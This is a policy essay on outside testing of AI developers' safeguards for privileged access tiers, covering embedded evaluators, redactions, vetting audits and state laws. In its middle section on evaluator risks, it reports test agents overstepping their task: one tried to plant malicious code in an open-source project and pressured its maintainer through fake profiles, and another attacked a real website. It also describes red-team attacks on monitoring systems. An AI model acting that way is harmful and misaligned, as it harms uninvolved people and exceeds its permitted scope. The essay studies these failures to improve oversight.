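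This may change. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, alongside METR. SecureBio has the expertise to review the biological section, and checking that a customer closes old accounts would be fairly ordinary work for a large consultancy. It's unclear whether either is doing this work. Anthropic gives them less access and more limited publication rights than it gives METR.

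### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators started working inside the companies partly because tests of a finished model miss too much. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model as well as on the model itself. One example it gives is whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. Anthropic's contractor gap would have been a good case for such a check.

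METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to what Apollo has in mind. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks from August. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that six METR employees had Anthropic equipment, workspace and internal tools.

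The resulting assessment was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which has no bearing on whether anyone would notice a stolen exemption. With employee-like access, METR could probably find out how many exemptions are in use and how Anthropic monitors them. The evidence on Anthropic may therefore be missing more because of which questions METR has taken on than because of limits on its access.

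Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets embedded evaluators from outside the company see the material and report their conclusions. This argument would apply well to exemptions too. METR, or someone with similar access, could read the unredacted account of manual vetting and say whether it seems adequate without explaining how to evade it.

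The scopes are narrower at OpenAI. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire analyses their internal workings. Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, quotes the terms of each agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further details.

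| Assessor | Main question | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems |
| Goodfire | What do models' internal workings reveal about problems during training? | Researchers working with OpenAI's own staff |
| METR | Did the largest reinforcement learning run produce misaligned behaviour, and do the monitors work? | Model versions and records from that run; the monitor test has only preliminary agreement |
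| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating? | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |

OpenAI says these first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". That leaves out customers on both default and privileged tiers. "Training" here means OpenAI's own training, so the assessments wouldn't cover a model that a customer had fine-tuned. METR's monitor test might be useful for customer monitoring if OpenAI uses similar systems for both, but outsiders don't know whether it does.

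OpenAI had set out wider ambitions two months earlier. As Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), it wanted assessors with partial knowledge of its safeguards to test whether those safeguards survive jailbreaks and prevent serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI also asked for realistic tests of how agents interact with access controls. Those tests concern whether a model can get past the controls around it, not whether a fake company can get an account.

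Critics have complained mainly about how little the assessors can see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

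OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Mowshowitz was glad that credible organisations were doing valuable work that OpenAI had allowed voluntarily, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise.

For privileged tiers, restrictions on talking to staff may matter more than restrictions on testing models. A setting that switches off the filters for the wrong people may not appear in any document, but somebody in customer support may have noticed it. Von Arx similarly says that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. An assessor who has to name the relevant people and files in advance is less likely to find a problem that the company doesn't know it has.

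### Redactions and delays

Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

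METR could at least disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers usually learn less from a developer's own redaction notice, which shows that something is missing but not how much it matters.

Readers don't always lose much when companies have the right to redact a report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the danger of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, apart from what the report noted, the companies hadn't held back anything important to its conclusions.

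OpenAI can ask its assessors to redact confidential information. According to Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, this can include the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

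Transluce has editorial control over its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Its November announcement provides for disclosure periods, but accounts of the scheme don't specify their length. METR's published terms at Anthropic mention redaction but not delayed publication.

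Similar rules could work for a review of customer vetting. If an evaluator got a fake biotech company approved, publishing the method immediately would help real attackers, so a delay would be reasonable. The AI company could also redact customers' names and the details of its background checks. It could still publish how many fake applications its reviewers had approved out of, say, 20.

### Evaluators can cause harm too

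There is a good argument for caution in giving outsiders this much access, because even a well-run evaluator can cause damage with an unprotected model.

In the clearest example, which AISI revealed on 4 August 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests targeted real people and organisations. The agents ran on Mythos 5, which has no cyber safeguards. In the most serious case, one reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project to solve the test. It created fake online profiles and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. Tighter control over what the agents could reach might have prevented this, but better vetting wouldn't have.

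The Next Web reports that all four of Anthropic's own incidents happened in tests built by one outside evaluator. In the first three to become known, a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

Evaluators' access can also be stolen. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes nobody got sensitive information. But if the key had been for an unprotected model, the attackers would have had much the same access as if they had stolen a key from an exempt customer.

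OpenAI seems to take this risk seriously with its assessors. It must approve each Transluce employee who joins the pilot, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. In this respect it is stricter with Transluce than with companies that have GPT-Rosalind or Daybreak, since those companies choose their own users.

These incidents are a reason to limit how many outsiders run powerful models without safeguards and to keep such tests off the open internet, but they are a much weaker reason not to test access controls. A tester can check whether a false application gets approved without using a dangerous model, because the developer can connect the approved account to an ordinary model. To check whether old accounts still work, a tester only has to log in.

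Outside evaluators can also test monitoring without much danger. In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each contributed one person to a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which METR wrote up in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. To test the monitoring of exempt customers, evaluators could add pre-written suspicious conversations to a copy of the logs, so no model would have to answer a dangerous question during the test.

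## Why these tiers get less published testing

Developers could test vetting and monitoring without much danger, yet nearly all the robustness results they publish are about attacks on the default tier. None of them appears to have explained why. The remedy depends on the reason, since a developer held back by its contracts would need different contracts, whereas one that hadn't thought of the test would only need to run it.

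### Commercial pressure

Large customers often want fewer refusals and more privacy, and they can switch to another developer. Testing the safeguards on their access also requires their cooperation. A drug company, for example, might have to let the developer plant fake weapons questions in its traffic, or check whether its former employees can still log in. A bad result could embarrass both the customer and the developer.

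There is good evidence that customers influence safeguards. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it told the press that the models refuse less when handling classified material (The Washington Times, 2025). A year later, it changed some of Fable 5's restrictions after a backlash, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests.

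These accounts show pressure to loosen safeguards, but none describes a company dropping a test or hiding a result to please a customer. When Anthropic changed its biology classifier to make the product more useful, it checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, so in that case the change led to more testing.

Another weakness of the commercial explanation is that developers publish a lot of bad news about the default tier, which also earns money. For example, OpenAI disclosed the UK institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in the model's system card. Some of the missing tests also need no help from customers. A developer can test its vetting with a fake application, which involves only its own reviewers. Commercial pressure is therefore a plausible reason for the lack of tests inside customers' accounts, but a weak one for the lack of vetting tests.

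### Customer confidentiality

Contracts limit what a developer can publish. Anthropic treats customers' content as confidential under its terms of service, and it cited confidentiality as its reason for withholding its documentation on partners' clouds. Classified work is more restricted, and Anthropic may be unable to publish even the number of people who use Claude Gov.

This is a good reason to withhold a customer's name or conversations, but not to withhold totals, which Anthropic already publishes for other sensitive subjects. Without identifying anyone, it has published the number of reports it made to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026 (15,079, broken down by how it found the material) and the number of accounts it banned in the second half of 2025 (1.45 million).

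Totals are less anonymous when a tier has few customers. One life sciences company can hold more than 90% of Anthropic's exemptions outside government. If Anthropic reported three cases of misuse by exempt customers, anyone who knew the company's identity would guess that the cases happened there. Anthropic could instead publish a range or combine the totals for several tiers.

A developer can publish the results of tests it stages itself without revealing customer data. For example, it could report that its reviewers approved 2 of 40 fake applications. Confidentiality therefore explains the lack of case histories and the near-total lack of information about classified networks, but not the lack of error rates for vetting.

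### Limited access for outsiders

Anyone can buy a chat subscription and try to jailbreak the model, but becoming an exempt customer requires a real organisation, a security review and, at Anthropic, an established relationship. A researcher who invented a biotech company to test the vetting would be lying to get access, and could face a ban or legal trouble.

Fine-tuning is also a privileged tier, but for years any developer with a credit card could use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and outside researchers produced most of the public evidence about how well its checks work. Nobody outside the companies has published a comparable study of classifier exemptions or of GPT-Rosalind. The tiers differ in other ways, but one would expect this pattern if access were the main obstacle for independent researchers.

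Anthropic could remove much of the obstacle by extending its bug bounty rules to permit false applications. Its bounties for security flaws and jailbreaks already let outsiders attack some of its systems. Companies often exclude attempts to deceive their staff from such programmes, because the attempts waste time and upset people, so Anthropic would probably want to approve a few testers and cap the number of applications.

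Access may be getting harder for third-party evaluators in one respect, because Anthropic developed practices for them to follow after its cybersecurity incidents. These practices needn't apply to tests of vetting, which don't require a dangerous model.

Limited access is a strong explanation for the lack of independent studies, but it doesn't explain the lack of internal ones, because developers have all the access they need. It also doesn't apply to the evaluators they invite in, including the assessors now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose published scopes don't include customer access.

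### Public safety

An attacker who knew exactly what reviewers look for could prepare an application to match. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cites "public safety considerations" for redactions beside its account of manual vetting and its search for leaked keys. It also redacts one of its eight threat variants entirely.

Secrecy probably matters more for customer vetting than for classifiers. Anthropic can often retrain a classifier when it learns of a jailbreak. If the vetting procedure leaked, reviewers would have to find new signs of honesty that an impostor couldn't easily fake, and there may not be many.

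An error rate reveals much less than the procedure, but it could still help an attacker choose between a false application and a jailbreak. A success rate of 2 in 40 fake applications would deter most people, but 20 in 40 would encourage them.

As with jailbreaks, developers could fix the weakness before publishing. Public safety is a strong reason to redact procedures and delay results, but not to withhold error rates permanently.

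### Small tiers with nothing to jailbreak

A developer with limited time might reasonably concentrate on the tier with the most users. The number of accounts Anthropic banned in six months is more than 100 times the maximum number of exemptions it had reported outside government.

The number of users is only a rough guide to risk, though. Suppose a public product has 10 million users, one in a million of them wants a weapon, and the safeguards stop 99.9% of those people. On average, 0.01 attackers get through. Now suppose an exempt tier has no safeguards and 10,000 users, who are ten times less likely to want a weapon. On average, 0.001 attackers get through. In this hypothetical case, the exempt tier has a thousandth of the users but a tenth of the risk, so it should get less testing than the public product, but much more than a thousandth as much.

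The example also leaves out theft. Anyone can try to steal an exempt account, so having fewer customers doesn't reduce the number of potential thieves. And some privileged tiers are not small. Anthropic's contractors numbered about 50,000, and the company puts no limit on Claude Gov users beyond its capacity.

Jailbreak tests make little sense where developers have switched the filters off, which fully explains why Anthropic has no bug bounty for exempt accounts. It doesn't explain the lack of tests of the controls that replace the filters. If vetting is the main protection, the equivalent of a jailbreak is a false application that gets approved.

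### The likeliest attacker

The best-documented explanation is that developers test against the attacker they consider most likely. Anthropic's published tests closely follow its ranking of threats, which puts public universal jailbreaks first and misuse of exemptions lower. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic rejected as disproportionate a stricter reading of its policy that would have required it to guard against every path to harm.

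Anthropic's goals for future testing follow the same ranking. thezvi lists the precautions Anthropic plans to have in place before AI greatly accelerates AI research, including internal red-teaming that finds jailbreaks better than all its bug bounty hackers combined. A team could meet that goal without trying to obtain an exempt account.

The categories in a risk report have a similar effect. Anthropic's reports cover biological and chemical weapons, misalignment and automated research, but not cyberattacks as a category of their own, which thezvi finds odd. Access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards therefore falls largely outside the document in which Anthropic argues that its safeguards are adequate. (A separate compliance framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025, does cover cyber risk.)

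Ranking threats is sensible, but a ranking can go out of date because better safeguards on the default tier make other routes relatively more attractive to attackers, as with OpenAI's cyber models.

A developer also can't rank routes it doesn't know about. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it periodically inventories its deployed models across "surfaces", meaning the products and platforms where people use them. Either the inventory left out the contractors' platforms or it did not reveal the fault there.

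### How attackers get in elsewhere

Computer security has much better data on how attackers behave. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, excluding accidents and misuse by insiders, attackers first got in using stolen or guessed credentials in 22% of breaches and through software flaws in 20%.

These figures support the AI developers' assumption that the typical attacker is an outsider, but they also show that outsiders get in with somebody's valid login about as often as by breaking the software. If the same were true of AI models, the developers' argument that an anonymous outsider is the most likely attacker would be a reason to test stolen accounts as thoroughly as jailbreaks.

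Fraud inside companies gives some idea of how long a trusted person's misconduct can go unnoticed. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners studied 1,921 cases for *Occupational Fraud 2024*. The typical scheme ran for 12 months before discovery, and 43% were discovered through a tip, far more than through any other method. Anthropic also learned about the misused contractor key from a tip.

Neither comparison provides much evidence of how many people would misuse an AI model to make a weapon. Most thieves and fraudsters want money, and very few people want to start an epidemic. Both studies also count only discovered cases. The comparisons are more useful for ranking the routes, because someone who wants access will usually take the easiest one, whatever they plan to do with it. For example, an attacker might well try a scientist's password before trying to beat a safeguard that takes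 experts 50 hours to defeat.

Banks and software companies consider these threats likely enough to test for. They commonly hire people to send their staff fake phishing emails, and they review who still has access to which systems. AI developers that ran similar tests would be adapting an established practice.

### What the rules require

Three US states have passed laws on the most capable models, and the European Union has a voluntary code. The state laws apply their fullest requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

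| Rule | What the developer reports | Safeguard results by access tier? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public summary of risk assessments and their results | Not among the listed contents | Must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | Not among the listed contents | The same |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | Not among the listed contents | The same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 |
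| EU code of practice | Detailed report to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Partly: differences in safeguards between model versions | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a report whenever a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A system card can serve as the report. The developer's own framework sets out how it decides whether a modification is substantial. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 might count as substantially modified, since OpenAI gave it further training. Switching off a filter for one customer doesn't change the model, so it probably wouldn't trigger a new report.

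Two definitions narrow the law further. The definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party the model mainly to develop or evaluate it, which probably covers the access given to contractors who rate and red-team Claude. The definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes lawful activity by the federal government. That rules out most use of Claude Gov, but not a crime committed by an employee with a security clearance.

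The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same two exclusions and the same list of contents, and Illinois's law mostly does too. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, developers there must summarise their risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took. The official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, also excludes access for research from its definition of "deploy".

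The incident-reporting rules would also not have covered the failures at Anthropic. California and New York require a report when a catastrophic risk causes harm, when access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model leads to death or injury, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Neither the contractor gap nor the misused key appears to fit any of these. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition that would include any theft of weights, even if it didn't lead to injury. A stolen exemption still wouldn't qualify on that ground, because it gives the thief use of the model but not its weights.

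The California and New York laws may even give developers a mild reason not to publish anything about a tier. Both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a developer that publishes nothing about a tier can't easily mislead anyone about it. The effect is probably small, since both laws protect statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, comes closest to covering access tiers. Developers that sign its safety chapter must tell the AI Office about the versions of a model they release, including how the safeguards differ between them. They must also make safeguards robust against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would clearly count as a version, but it is less clear whether an ordinary model with its filters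 off for one customer would. In either case, the detailed report goes to the regulator, so the public might see only a summary.

Illinois's new audit requirement is the most promising. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the rest of the Illinois law as modelled substantially on California's and New York's. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work as intended. That distinction is important because Anthropic's classifiers were well documented during the eleven months when they weren't running on the contractors' platforms.

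Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must be independent, have expertise in frontier model safety, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report. Whether an auditor looks at privileged tiers may depend on what the developer has promised in its safety framework. An auditor can ask for proof if the framework commits the developer to vetting exempt customers, but has less reason to look if the framework doesn't mention those customers.

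### A confidential audit with published totals

An audit could meet most objections about confidentiality and public safety if the auditor saw everything and the public saw only totals. METR has already worked in roughly this way for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which drew on five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate wherever non-public evidence had informed its conclusions.

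Anthropic requires vendors that handle its data to undergo independent security audits and hold recognised certifications. Customers with exemptions could accept a similar condition.

For privileged tiers, the auditor would read the full vetting procedure and customer list, then run tests without warning the staff involved. An annual summary might give the results.

| Test | Classifier exemptions | Partner-only model |
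|---|---|---|
| Fake applications approved | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Typical time to cancel a key planted on a criminal market | 9 hours | 31 hours |
| Planted misuse that monitoring flagged | 33 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Former employees' accounts still open after 30 days | 4 of 200 | 0 of 60 |

The summary would also give the rough number of users in each tier and the share of genuine applicants whom reviewers rejected. Without that share, readers couldn't tell whether a developer had got a perfect score on fake applications by rejecting almost everyone. The auditor would give the developer time to fix serious weaknesses, perhaps 90 days, and then publish the original and retest results. The auditor would also have to disclose whether any redaction had removed something important to its conclusions.

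If each fake application took 15 hours to prepare and 5 hours to review, a test using 40 of them would take 800 hours, or about five months of one person's work. That is less than half the 1,736 hours that attackers spent on Anthropic's production classifiers in a single round of testing. The results would also be imprecise, because two approvals out of 40 are consistent with a true approval rate from about 1% to 17%. Small changes from year to year would be hard to distinguish from chance.

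Testing these tiers would require customers to agree to planted questions in their traffic and checks on their staff accounts, and some would refuse or ask for a discount. Classified networks would need an auditor with a security clearance, whose findings might never become public. The auditor would also become a target for attackers, since it would hold the vetting procedure and the names of the customers worth stealing from. It should probably read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises and take no copies.

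An auditor that depends on the developer for its fees may be too lenient, and reviewers may learn to recognise the kind of fake company that one auditor creates. Changing auditors every few years would help with both problems, but few organisations have the expertise so far.

Developers could start this testing without waiting for a new law. Anthropic's scaling policy already has rules for choosing external reviewers and giving them access. A developer could also commit to the tests in its safety framework. It would then have some incentive to follow through, because New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first failure to comply with one's own framework and up to $3 million for later ones. However, the risk of fines also gives developers a reason to commit to less in their frameworks.

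Regulators could counter that by asking every large developer for the same figures. New York is setting up an office with power to make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). From 2028 the office must also publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to the law and include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The report could include totals for each access tier if developers had them.
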